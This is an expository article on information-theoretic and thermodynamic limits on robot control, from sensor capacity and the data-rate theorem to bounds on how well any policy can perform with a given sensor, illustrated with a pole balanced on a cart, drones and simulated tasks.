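# Information-theoretic and thermodynamic limits on robots and other embodied AI

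## What does it mean for information theory or physics to limit a robot?

An embodied AI system senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a drone or a driverless car. Mathematicians, engineers and physicists have proved bounds on how well such machines can perform, given the information their sensors provide, the time they take to react, the computing they can do and the energy they can use. Much of this theory grew out of work on subjects such as telegraph lines, feedback amplifiers and the heat that computers give off. Applied to a robot, each result gives a ceiling, which is a proved upper bound on performance together with the assumptions under which it holds.

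If robots are reaching such limits, progress in robotics will slow however good the software gets, and even a very capable AI will have only limited power over the physical world. If they are not, progress is limited by something else, such as training data, motors or cost, which engineers may be able to overcome.

### The loop from world to action and back

A cart carries an upright pole on a hinge, and the pole will fall unless the cart moves to balance it. A camera measures the pole's lean, a computer chooses a push, and a motor drives the cart left or right, which changes the lean. The task is simple enough to analyze exactly, but it is unstable, so uncorrected errors grow.

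*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes this kind of loop with four variables: the state of the environment, the sensor reading, the robot's memory and the action. For the cart, the state is the lean, how fast the lean is changing, and the cart's position and speed. Memory matters because a single image shows the lean, but it takes at least two to work out how fast the lean is changing. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action.

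*Higher coordination with less control* (2009) draws the same loop as a causal graph, in which two probability rules connect the robot to its surroundings. The first gives the probability of each sensor reading given the state of the world, and the second gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A designer can change everything between reading and action, but the sensor determines the first rule and the physics of the cart and pole determines the second. A limit that follows from these two rules alone therefore holds for any policy.

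An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions chosen without using sensor readings. It works for a pole that hangs down, because the pole settles by itself, but it eventually fails for a pole that stands upright. Balancing an upright pole requires feedback, which means choosing actions based on new observations.

### Measuring what a sensor delivers

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon defined the entropy of an uncertain outcome, in bits, as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. When n outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so a lean angle that is equally likely to take any of 32 values has 5 bits.

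Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X for someone who knows Y. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and calls out the result, and a listener mishears one call in a hundred. Each toss has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.081 bits remain after the call because the listener does not know which calls were misheard, so the listener gains 0.919 bits per toss. Shannon worked through the equivalent case of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second. The line conveys 919 bits a second, fewer than the 990 symbols that arrive correctly, because the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong. If half of all calls were misheard, the listener would be right half the time by chance and would learn nothing about the tosses.

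Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second or per use, at which a noisy link can carry information reliably. It equals the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can produce. For the listener who mishears one call in a hundred, the capacity is 0.919 bits per toss, and a fair coin reaches that capacity. With the nine-in-ten coin, the listener receives only 0.41 bits per toss, because the outcome is easier to predict. Shannon proved that suitable encoding can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, and that no encoding can do so at a rate above it.

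For a continuous signal, such as the voltage from an angle sensor, his formula is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the range of frequencies that the link passes), S is the average power of the signal and N is the average power of the noise. The formula assumes thermal noise spread evenly over the band, and a cap on the signal's average power. Say the pole's lean varies with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the sensor follows changes up to 50 hertz. Power goes as the square of amplitude, so S/N is 900 and the capacity is 50 × log₂ 901, about 490 bits per second. A 50-hertz band allows 100 independent readings a second, so each is worth at most 4.9 bits, enough to tell about 30 different leans apart. Halving the amplitude of the noise adds only about 100 bits per second.

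Unlike a telegraph line, a sensor receives a signal that nobody has encoded for it. A camera watching the pole therefore conveys the mutual information between the pole's lean and the camera's reading, and the channel capacity is only an upper limit on that amount. Shannon also noted that nearly ideal encoding generally requires a long delay at both ends, and a falling pole leaves no time for one.

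Information also flows through the other half of the loop, from the motor to later sensor readings. Salge and colleagues call the capacity of that channel the robot's empowerment. It measures how much the robot can change the world in ways it can perceive. Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states that the robot can reach. A cart that can end up in any of eight distinguishable places has 3 bits of empowerment. It has none if it is jammed against a wall or if its motor or camera is dead.

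### Why more processing cannot add information

Call the state of the world X, the reading Y and the action Z. The policy has access to Y and not to X, so the action depends on the world only by way of the reading, a chain that mathematicians write X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality holds for every such chain:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. Take the information that Y and Z together carry about X, and split it in two different ways:

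I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Given the reading, the action adds no information about the world, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. The two sides are equal only when the action preserves all the reading's information about the world.

Shannon gave a version of this in an appendix, and allowed the processing to include random steps. In notes for a Duke University course, Xie writes, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". If the listener in the coin example passes the result on to a third person, who also mishears one call in a hundred, the third person gets 0.86 bits a toss, down from 0.919. No skill at interpreting the calls can recover the lost information.

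The inequality covers every function from readings to actions, so it still holds when a neural network does the processing, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion, and whether people trained it or wrote it by hand. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, use "fundamental limit" in this sense, to mean a bound on a given task that holds whatever the form of the policy, however engineers arrive at it, and however much computing they have. Tesla favours cars with only cameras, for instance, while Waymo fits its cars with a richer set of sensors, and the paper asks whether a camera-only car has a minimum collision rate that no software can beat.

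The inequality does not limit what a robot knows before a reading arrives. A large network may have learned from a great deal of video how poles fall, so it starts with a good idea of which leans are likely. That knowledge reduces H(X), the uncertainty before the reading. Y can also be a series of readings. A policy with memory can average a hundred noisy measurements and do far better than one that uses only the latest, and the bound then applies to the whole history.

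Over many steps, the chain becomes a loop, because a robot's actions affect its later sensor readings. A robot can move its camera to get a better view, and a policy that balances well changes how much there is to see. The information that a sensor delivers over a whole task therefore depends partly on the policy, and a bound meant to hold for any policy has to account for this effect under every possible policy.

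How well a robot performs depends on its task as well as on how many bits its sensors provide. Majumdar and colleagues describe a drone flying among obstacles. If the obstacles always leave the same gap, an open-loop policy gets through, so even a very poor depth sensor will do. If the gap moves, the same sensor may limit how often the drone arrives safely. Deriving a performance ceiling from a limit on information therefore requires a second mathematical result that relates bits to success at a particular task.

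### What the ceilings depend on

Other parts of the control loop besides the sensor can also limit a robot. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) list classical results that each deal with one class of problem. These include the sampling theorem, which gives how often one must measure a signal to reconstruct it, and Bode's integral, which describes the tradeoffs of suppressing disturbances by feedback. They also include data-rate theorems, which give the bits per second needed to control an unstable system, and limits that slow perception puts on agile flight. The table sorts limits by what they depend on.

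| The ceiling depends on | In the case of the pole | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its dynamics | A short pole topples faster than a long one | An easier task, such as a longer pole |
| The sensor | Noise hides small leans | A better sensor, or a second one |
| Time | The pole goes on falling while camera, computer and motor respond | Faster parts |
| Memory and representation | A policy that stores the lean in whole degrees treats 0.2 and 0.4 degrees alike | More memory, finer resolution |
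| Computing | Finding the best series of pushes may take longer than the fall | Faster chips, better algorithms |
| Experience | After few trials, the robot has only a rough estimate of the pole's length and weight | More trials, or knowledge built in beforehand |
| Energy | Motor and computer share a battery, and erasing a bit releases a minimum of heat, the Landauer cost | More power, better cooling, more efficient parts |

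Resolution in the table means the smallest difference in the world that a robot's sensors, memory or representations keep apart.

Limits that come from the task, the sensor or delay can hold for any policy, because they place no restriction on the policy itself. Limits on memory, computing and experience apply only to policies that store a given number of bits, perform a given number of operations per step, or have learned from a given number of trials, and a better design may need less of each. Majumdar and colleagues derive limits from imperfect sensing, and they name onboard computing and memory as resources that still need a similar analysis.

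*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes rating machines in bits per joule, both for what they learn about their surroundings and for their control over them. It treats the results as relative to a benchmark rather than as universal constants. Any such figure also depends on the accounting boundary, which is the choice of which energy flows and which blank memory to count.

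In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) assumes that any physical agent has finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to its environment, and calls these "physical hard limits". Li argues that these limits, together with the heat released by erasing information, force an intelligent agent to represent the world in discrete symbols. The premise is reasonable, but a finite limit can be a million times higher than a task requires, in which case it does not explain how the robot behaves. Showing that a limit affects a particular robot requires quantifying both the limit and what the robot's task requires.

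### Telling whether a ceiling binds

A ceiling is binding when actual performance lies so close to it that doing better requires raising it. The basic test is a comparison. Let U be the proved upper bound, L the best score that any actual policy has reached, and R* the best score that any policy could reach, which is usually unknown. Then L ≤ R* ≤ U, apart from sampling error in the trials. (Control engineers often minimise a cost instead of maximising a score, so in their papers the ceiling on performance appears as a floor under the cost.)

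Suppose the balancing robot's score is the share of trials in which the pole stays up for a minute, and the bound for its camera is 95%. If the best known policy scores 93%, the camera limits the robot, and better software can gain at most two percentage points. If the best known policy scores 60%, the gap of 35 points is the sum of U − R*, the amount by which the bound is loose, and R* − L, the amount by which the policy is weak, and comparing the score with the bound doesn't show how large each amount is.

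A bound can be loose because it overestimates how much information a sensor provides. Majumdar and colleagues used an older method that counts the information the sensor would provide about a system under open-loop control, which uses no feedback. Across many trials, a toppling pole's angle might then spread over about 30 degrees, and with sensor noise of 0.1 degrees each reading could carry up to 8.2 bits. A policy that holds the pole to within about 0.3 degrees leaves at most 1.7 bits in each reading. As Pacelli and Theodorou point out, the older method's overestimate is worst where feedback works best. In bad cases the bound becomes vacuous, ruling out only success rates above 100%.

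The same quantities can also reveal weaknesses in a robot's policy. *Tri-Info* (2026) uses entropy and mutual information, estimated over a moving window of recent steps, to predict failures in robots that run vision-language-action models (large neural networks that map camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions). When a robot freezes, the entropy of its actions drops sharply. In a "phantom grasp", the robot keeps moving, but its observations no longer guide its actions. Its sensor readings may still contain all the information the task needs, in which case a better camera would not help.

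Researchers can estimate how much of the gap comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak policy in several ways. They can study a version of the task small enough to solve exactly, which gives R* for that version. They can look for a tighter bound or a better policy and see whether the bound falls or the score rises. They can also change only one part of the robot. If a sharper camera does not improve the score, the old camera was not limiting that policy, although it might still limit a better one. Majumdar and colleagues add a test that does not require knowing R*. If a policy with one sensor scores above the upper bound for a second sensor, no software can make a robot with the second sensor match that score.

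All these comparisons depend on the model of the robot used to calculate the bound. If the real camera is less noisy than the model assumes, a policy can score above the calculated bound without contradicting any theorem. If the camera is noisier, the true bound is lower than the calculated one, and the camera may already be limiting performance even when the calculation suggests plenty of room for improvement.

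## How much information does it take to keep a system under control?

A robot that balances a pole faces uncertainty from random disturbances, which push the pole about, and from the pole's instability, which magnifies every small error. The robot can learn what has happened only from its sensors, so there should be some minimum rate of information below which no policy can keep the pole balanced.

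The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early version of this idea in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a gust can push a drone in any of eight ways, and the drone has four countermoves. If each countermove gives a different outcome for every gust, the drone cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below two. Equivalently, 3 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves at least 1 bit of variation in the outcome. This limit doesn't apply when different gusts lead to the same outcome without a change of countermove, as with a drone heavy enough to stay still in every gust.

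### What a controller gains from each bit

Having enough countermoves is no use to a drone that cannot tell which one to make. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much observation helps. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's choice of action. Control reduces the entropy by ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and

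ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any fixed action can produce from any starting distribution, and I(X;C) is the information that the choice of action carries about the state. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely and the controller can't see which one the system is in, neither action reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty. A controller that sees the state can leave 0 alone and flip 1, so the system always ends at 0, and 1 bit of observation has removed 1 bit of entropy. If the controller misreads the state one time in a hundred, it receives 0.919 bits of information, as in the coin example,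 and removes the same amount of entropy. A "reset to 0" button would change the problem, because it sends both states to 0 without any observation.

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) point out that once a feedback controller has taken its reading, it is an open-loop controller working on a narrower range of states. This gives a short proof that feedback can remove at most I(X;C) + ΔH_open bits of uncertainty. The reading removes I(X;C) bits, the action then removes at most ΔH_open from what is left, and averaging over the different actions cannot reduce the uncertainty further.

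The bound holds for any policy, but only for a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the many-step version very weak, because it leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. A policy with memory can exploit those correlations.

Touchette and Lloyd also considered a chaotic system in which every available action increases uncertainty. ΔH_open is then negative, and the controller has to gather information at every step to keep the uncertainty from growing. The same is true when controlling an unstable machine.

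### The data-rate theorem

Take a system with one state variable x, which grows by a factor a at each step unless something corrects it:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t

where u_t is the correction. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of length L. One step later the interval has length aL. The correction slides the interval along but doesn't shrink it, since it adds the same amount wherever x really is. Only a new message can shrink the interval. A message of R bits distinguishes 2^R cases, so at best it cuts the interval into 2^R equal pieces and picks out one of them, of length aL/2^R. The uncertainty grows forever unless 2^R is at least a, which means that R must be at least log₂ a.

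With several variables, the interval becomes a region in several dimensions. Each step stretches the region along certain directions by factors called eigenvalues, written λ, and multiplies its volume by the product of their sizes. Directions with |λ| below 1 shrink without help, so the controller can ignore them. The remaining directions give the expansion rate, which is the rate at which uncertainty about an unstable system grows when nothing corrects it:

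R_exp = Σ log₂|λ| bits per step, summed over the eigenvalues with |λ| ≥ 1

By the data-rate theorem, no policy can keep a linear system's state within bounds with fewer than R_exp bits per step, but suitable coding can do it at any higher rate. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) traces how the theorem has been extended to noisy and nonlinear systems. Near a balance point, the same formula applies to a nonlinear system, using the eigenvalues of its linear approximation. Keeping the system inside a larger region, or recovering it from any starting state, has its own minimum rate.

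R_exp is often a fraction of a bit, which a system can achieve on average by varying the length of its messages. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that if every message must be one of M symbols, the smallest M that works is one more than the growth factor a rounded down to a whole number. One bit per step is therefore enough for any single-variable system that grows by less than a factor of 2.

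When disturbances never exceed some size B, the one-bit controller tracks an upper limit C on the size of x, receives only the sign of x, and pushes back by aC/2. The new limit is aC/2 + B. With a = 1.5, B = 1 and a starting limit of 10, the limit falls to 8.5, then 7.4, then 6.5, and settles at 4. If disturbances have no maximum size, the sensor must sometimes use its bit to report whether x is still inside the limit. When x has escaped, the controller searches ever larger intervals until it finds x again.

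All this assumes that the controller knows the growth factor a exactly. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, studied controllers that know it only to within a margin. If the factor is exactly 2, the minimum is 1 bit per step. If it could be anything from 1.65 to 2.35, their formula gives 1.28 bits, which is more than the 1.23 bits needed for a factor known to be 2.35. Once the margin reaches 1 in either direction, no data rate is enough. These results cover a restricted class of controllers, which do not learn the growth factor while running.

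### How many bits a pole needs

For a weight on a light rod of length l, standing on a much heavier cart, a small lean θ obeys θ″ = (g/l)θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². One combination of the lean and its speed grows at a rate of √(g/l) per second, and another decays at the same rate. Errors in the cart's position don't grow exponentially, so they add nothing to the expansion rate. An error that grows at rate λ per second is multiplied by e^λ every second, so controlling it requires λ/ln 2 bits per second, or one bit each time the error doubles.

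| Length of pole | Growth rate (per second) | Time for an error to double | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99 | 0.70 s | 1.4 bits per second |
| 1 m | 3.13 | 0.22 s | 4.5 bits per second |
| 10 cm | 9.90 | 0.07 s | 14.3 bits per second |

A modest camera with 640 by 480 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 74 million bits per second, some 16 million times what balancing the 1-metre pole requires. Most of those bits describe the rest of the room, but even if only one in a million described the pole's lean, the camera would still supply 16 times the minimum. The 50-hertz angle sensor described earlier has a capacity of about 490 bits per second, roughly 100 times the minimum. The data-rate theorem would rule that sensor out only if the pole were less than a tenth of a millimetre long, and delay would already prevent the robot from balancing poles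 much longer than that.

The theorem therefore rarely constrains a robot that carries its own sensors. It matters more when many machines share a slow radio link, the setting much of the theory was written for.

Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theory on a real pendulum, an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood that two small propellers kept upright. The pendulum's growth rate was 7.32 per second, so its expansion rate was 10.56 bits per second. The researchers balanced it with messages containing only 8.66 bits per second.

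This doesn't violate the theorem, because the timing of the messages also carried information. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far from the true state, so the arrival of a message told the controller something about the state. *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018) reports the same effect in a simulated pole on a cart. Delay makes the timing less informative. When the longest delay was 6 milliseconds, the real pendulum stayed up with 1-bit messages, but at 15 milliseconds the design required 7 bits per message, and the sensor also sent messages more often.

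Controlling a system well takes more information than just keeping it upright. *Online variable-length source coding for minimum bitrate LQG control* (2023) simulated a pole on a cart with 100 readings a second, and scored control by a penalty that rises with the square of the errors and of the motor effort. The minimum data rate is modest if a higher penalty is acceptable, but it rises steeply as the penalty approaches the lowest that a controller with perfect measurements could achieve.

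### When physics fixes the sensor

The data-rate theorem assumes that the sensor measures the state perfectly and an encoder then chooses which bits to send, so information is lost only between the sensor and the controller. A real camera has no such encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* that growing bandwidth has moved the bottleneck from communication to sensing in humanoid robots and driverless cars. They don't support this with measurements of robots, but their argument is a good reason to want a theorem about sensors.

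They supplied one, and extended it in a longer paper, *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They use directed information, which counts only what each reading adds about the state beyond what earlier readings revealed, so it avoids the memory problem that weakened Touchette and Lloyd's bound over many steps.

The proof keeps a running account of uncertainty. Let h_t be the entropy of the unstable part of the state just before reading number t, given all earlier readings, and let I_t be the new information in that reading. Then

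h_{t+1} = h_t + R_exp − I_t

If I_t averages less than R_exp, the entropy rises without limit. A state that stays within bounds cannot have unlimited entropy, so a sensor that delivers less than R_exp per step cannot keep the system under control. This threshold is the same as in the data-rate theorem, and it holds for any policy and for any sensor whose reading depends only on the current state, however noisy or nonlinear the sensor is. Random disturbances can only increase h_{t+1}, so the sensor must still meet the threshold when they are present.

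Li and colleagues also give a test that engineers can calculate. If a sensor adds Gaussian noise to the quantity it measures, each reading carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits by Shannon's formula, where S and N are now the variances of the quantity and the noise. Suppose a robot must keep a 1-metre pole within a standard deviation of 3 degrees, using 100 readings a second. The expansion rate is 0.045 bits per reading, so the test rules out any sensor whose noise has a standard deviation above about 12 degrees, and a sensor with 0.1 degrees of noise passes easily.

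Passing the test does not guarantee success. Suppose a sensor measures how far a pole leans but not in which direction. After many readings, the robot's probability distribution for the lean may have two sharp peaks, one on each side of upright. The entropy is low and keeps falling as the peaks sharpen, but the robot's best single estimate is still badly wrong.

The rate that Li and colleagues prove sufficient is therefore R_exp + R_NG. R_NG is the average growth per step, in bits, of the gap between the entropy of the robot's actual uncertainty and that of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same spread. It is zero for linear sensors with Gaussian noise. It is also zero for a calibrated camera below saturation if the signal entering its response curve is linear with Gaussian noise. The proof also assumes that no random disturbances occur and that the remaining uncertainty is reasonably regular.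 It is not known whether a system with a positive R_NG needs the extra information or whether a better proof would remove the term.

### What precision costs

*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that keeps a system's errors small, not just within bounds, despite random disturbances. If the controller suddenly stopped, the system's possible states would begin to spread out and its entropy would rise. The passive entropy rate is the speed of that rise at the moment the controller stops, and the controller needs at least that much information per second.

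The bound holds because entropy stays constant in a steady state. The controller must therefore remove uncertainty as fast as disturbances add it, which it can do only by using information about the state. The bound covers every policy, including those with memory. It assumes that the system's uncontrolled motion depends only on its current state, and that the controller holds a steady state instead of moving the system from one place to another.

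For a drifting particle, the bound depends on how precisely the controller holds its position. If the controller keeps the position in a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², the distribution's entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. Without control, the variance would grow by 2D per second, where D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how strongly disturbances jostle the particle. Differentiating the entropy gives a passive entropy rate of D/σ² in natural units, or 1.44 D/σ² bits per second. No other distribution with the same variance has a lower rate.

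If D is 1 square millimetre per second, holding the particle to a standard deviation σ of 1 millimetre takes 1.44 bits per second. Holding it to 0.1 millimetres takes 144 bits per second, and 0.01 millimetres takes 14,400. Each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as much information, so the requirement has no upper limit. If errors also grow at a rate λ, the requirement becomes 1.44(λ + D/σ²) bits per second. The λ term comes from the data-rate theorem's requirement for stability, and the D/σ² term is the additional information needed for precision.

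Countering random drift can take more information than an ordinary sensor supplies. Suppose a sensor reads the drifting particle's position 100 times a second, with 0.1 millimetres of noise. The variance grows by 0.02 square millimetres between readings, so if it is s just before a reading, that reading has to bring it down to s − 0.02. This takes ½ log₂(s/(s − 0.02)) bits, while the reading supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + s/0.01). As s gets smaller, the controller needs more information from each reading but gets less. The two amounts are equal when s is 0.027, which is a standard deviation of 0.165 millimetres just before each reading, and no policy can do better with that sensor.

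In other systems precision is much cheaper. Leighton and colleagues analyse a single noisy bit that flips at random once a second on average, and a controller that tries to keep it at 0. The bound is

(2p − 1) γ log₂(p/(1 − p)) bits per second

where γ is the flip rate and p is the share of time that the bit spends at 0. For p = 70% this is 0.4 × 1.22, or about 0.49 bits per second. For 99% it is 6.5, and for 99.9% about 9.9, so each further factor of ten in reliability adds only a few bits per second.

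The controller that needs the least information to keep the bit at its target sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong value by design. At the 70% target, it does this at a rate of about 0.43 per second, and it corrects a wrong bit at a rate of about 2.3 per second. A controller that never flips a correct bit needs more information, because it must establish with certainty that the bit is wrong before each flip.

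Bacteria may work close to limits of this kind. Leighton and colleagues cite estimates that a bacterium swimming towards food uses only around 0.01 bits of information per second. They prove that when information is that scarce and the bacterium can sense only whether conditions are improving, the best strategy is simply to reverse direction at well-chosen moments, as some species do.

### Bodies that need less control

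A body can also remove uncertainty by itself, as the reset button did. If a spring pulls the drifting particle back towards its target, so that errors decay at a rate k per second, the passive entropy rate falls to 1.44(D/σ² − k) bits per second. Holding the particle to 0.1 millimetres took 144 bits per second without a spring. With k = 50 it takes 72, and with k = 100 it takes none, because the spring alone holds the particle that tightly. The data-rate theorem does not show this saving, because its minimum rate is zero for any system that is already stable. However, the spring helps only with the position it is built around, and a robot that has to work in many positions must push against it.

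Roboticists have long suspected that good bodies simplify control in this way, and some have tried to measure the effect in bits. Patterson (2026), in *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory*, compared two kinds of robot leg in simulation, one with a stiff transmission and a low gear ratio, the other with a spring between motor and joint. The main measure was how much information the leg's motion provides about the force from the ground, beyond what the motor commands already provide.

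Without control, the springy leg carried more information in total, because the spring gives it a second way to vibrate. When a controller regulated the force on the ground, the stiff leg carried more information beyond the motor commands, especially about fast changes.

Patterson then trained policies for six versions of a four-legged robot on rough ground. Versions whose motors had heavy rotors tracked the commanded speed worse, and their motion also carried less information about random pushes. An older measure of the body's contribution, which is based on how well the current state predicts the next one given the action, did not match how well the robots performed. It gave one springy design twice the score of the rigid design, although both had the same median tracking error. Patterson calls the whole-robot results preliminary. The figures also depend on an assumed resolution for the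 body's state, and they don't show how many bits per second of control a better leg saves.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, objects to the whole approach. Hoffmann argues that describing the passive dynamic walker as computation adds nothing, because this pair of mechanical legs, which walks down a gentle slope without motors or a controller, is simply physics. Hoffmann also argues that the equations of motion describe bodies more naturally than entropy does, and that engineers who want a better robot should optimise its task performance directly. On this view, information theory is more useful for studying perception.

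Patterson's own results partly support the objection. An ordinary analysis of the leg's vibrations had already shown the advantage of stiff transmissions, and the information measures mostly reproduced that finding. But the objection does not affect the data-rate theorem or the passive entropy rate. Both represent the body only through its equations of motion, as a growth rate or a restoring force, and the bits measure how much the controller has to learn about the state.

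## How well can any policy perform with a given sensor?

A robot that meets the data-rate theorem's minimum can avoid losing control, but its owner will usually want to know how well it can do a task, such as how often a drone can fly past obstacles without hitting one. *Fundamental Performance Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control and Policy Learning* (Majumdar and Pacelli, 2022) gives a general method for using a sensor's information to calculate an upper limit on this performance. Majumdar and colleagues then extended the method, and they call the limit the sensor's task-relevant information potential.

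### Turning bits into a success rate

Take a robot that makes one decision and earns a reward between 0 and 1. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, its expected reward is its success rate. The ceiling depends on two numbers. One is q, the best expected reward that any open-loop policy can earn, which for a single decision means always taking the same action. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state of the world, in bits. The ceiling is the largest p for which

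p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the success rates p and q, which measures in bits how far apart they are. It is zero when p equals q and grows as p rises above q, so a more informative sensor allows a higher success rate.

Suppose a ball goes left or right with equal chance, and the robot must choose a side to catch it. Always choosing left succeeds half the time, so q is 0.5. If the sensor gives 0.5 bits, no policy can catch more than about 89% of the balls. A sensor that indicates the wrong side 11% of the time gives this much information, and a robot that always follows it reaches the 89% limit.

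The proof compares the robot with an imaginary twin that gets random readings unrelated to the ball. These readings don't help the twin, so its success rate is at most q. By definition, I is the divergence between the robot's joint distribution of state and reading and the twin's. Success or failure results from processing the state and reading, and processing cannot increase a divergence, just as it cannot increase mutual information. The divergence between the two success rates is therefore at most I, which gives the inequality. The argument holds for any policy, even one with perfect knowledge of how balls move and how the sensor errs, so extra training data cannot raise the limit.

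This result is a form of Fano's inequality, which relates errors in guessing a signal to the information received about it. Statisticians also use Fano's inequality to study learning from limited data. For the ball, an earlier general version gives an upper bound of 108% on the success rate, which rules out nothing. Majumdar and colleagues showed that their bound is always at least as tight as the earlier one.

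The upper limit on performance depends on the task as well as the sensor. If the ball is equally likely to go left or right, a robot that gets 0.1 bits of information from its sensor can catch at most 68% of the balls. If the ball goes left nine times in ten, a robot that always moves left catches 90%, and the limit with 0.1 bits is 99%.

That second ceiling is too high. It reaches 100% at 0.15 bits, although catching every ball would take 0.47 bits, the full entropy of the ball's direction. A ceiling based only on the number of bits also doesn't account for how the information arrives. For example, a sensor that shows the correct side half the time and is blank otherwise gives 0.5 bits, so the ceiling for evenly divided balls is again 89%. But the robot has to guess whenever the sensor is blank, so it can catch only 75%.

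Majumdar and colleagues therefore allow other measures of divergence. One is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It gives a ceiling of 75% for the sensor that goes blank and 89% for the sensor that errs, and both are exact. Every measure in the family gives a valid ceiling, so an engineer can try several and keep the lowest.

### Several decisions in a row

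When a task has several steps, each action affects what later readings can reveal, so the method works backwards from the last step. It first assumes that the robot reached that step through a fixed sequence of actions, without using its sensor. That sequence determines which states are likely, how much the last reading reveals about them, and how much the best fixed action would earn. The one-step formula then gives a ceiling for the last step.

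One step earlier, the robot takes a fixed action and afterwards earns at most the ceiling for the last step. The sum of the two takes the place of the open-loop reward, and the formula raises it according to the information in that step's reading. With n steps left, the calculation is

C_t = n × p(q, I_t), where q = (r_t + C_{t+1})/n

Here C_t is the ceiling from step t onwards, r_t is the expected reward at step t, I_t is the information in the reading, and p(q, I_t) is the solution of the one-step inequality. The calculation uses the action that maximizes r_t + C_{t+1}. Dividing by n keeps q between 0 and 1. Repeating the calculation back to the first step, for every possible sequence of earlier actions, gives a ceiling for the whole task.

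### Three simulated tasks

Majumdar and colleagues first tested the method on the lava problem, a small standard problem in which a robot must act with imperfect sensing. Five positions lie in a row, with a goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot starts at random on one of the four safe positions. At each of five steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0.1 at any other safe position and 0 in the lava. Once it reaches the goal or the lava, it stays there. The robot can reach the goal from any start by moving left once and then right twice. On average, it earns 3.425 with this fixed sequence, and would earn 4.1 if it always knew its position.

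With a sensor that named one of the five positions at random, and so gave no information, the method returned a ceiling of 3.5. The formula gives the open-loop reward of 3.425 when I is zero, so the difference is presumably rounding. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, and finding the best policy took about 20 seconds for each sensor, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the ceiling. Total variation gave the lowest ceilings for inaccurate sensors, and a different measure gave the lowest ceilings for more accurate ones.

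In the second task, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball. Its reward at each of five steps is 1 directly below the ball and falls to 0 at a distance of half a metre. The ball is as likely to drift left as right, so no fixed sequence of actions works well. The researchers compared the ceilings with the scores of a conventional controller that filters its noisy readings and plans ahead. With a perfect sensor, this controller scored above the ceiling for a noisy sensor, which proves that no software using the noisy sensor can match that score.

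However, the noisy sensor in that comparison is very poor. Its error in measuring the ball's sideways velocity has a standard deviation of 0.75 metres per second, while the velocity itself has a standard deviation of only 0.2 metres per second. The first reading therefore carries about 0.05 bits of information about that velocity.

The third task is closer to practical robotics. Six cylinders stand at random places about a metre ahead of the robot, which takes a single reading from a depth sensor and then chooses one of ten preset paths. The sensor measures distances along several rays. The robot's expected reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. The researchers used many simulated scenes to estimate the open-loop reward and the information, and added a margin for sampling error so that each ceiling holds with 95% confidence.

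No policy could score above 0.79 with a 5-ray sensor. A neural network using a 50-ray sensor scored about 0.86, so the 5-ray sensor is worse for this task whatever software processes its readings. The researchers proved in the same way that a sensor range of 1.5 metres is better than 0.9 metres, and that depth errors of 0.1 metres are better than errors of 0.4 metres.

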